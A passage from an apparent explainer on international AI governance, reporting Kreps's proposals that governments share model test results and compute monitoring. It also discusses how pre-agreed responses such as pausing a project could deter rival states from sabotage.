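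Shared measurements would still be valuable. Kreps suggests that governments and companies monitor one another's published test results and use of computing power, and agree on common methods for simulating crises. If two governments gave the same tests to the same model, they could at least find out whether they disagreed about the model or about the test. Kreps admits that a country that opens up may lose out to one that stays secret, so she expects any openness to come in small, verifiable steps.

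More accurate measurements would reduce false alarms, but they could also confirm that a project was about to cross the line. In the example, a rival would have much less reason to wait after a reliable measurement of 20 than after a forecast of 20. Governments that shared their measurements would therefore need to agree beforehand on what the developer must do after a bad result, such as pausing the project, so that the rival had an alternative to sabotage.
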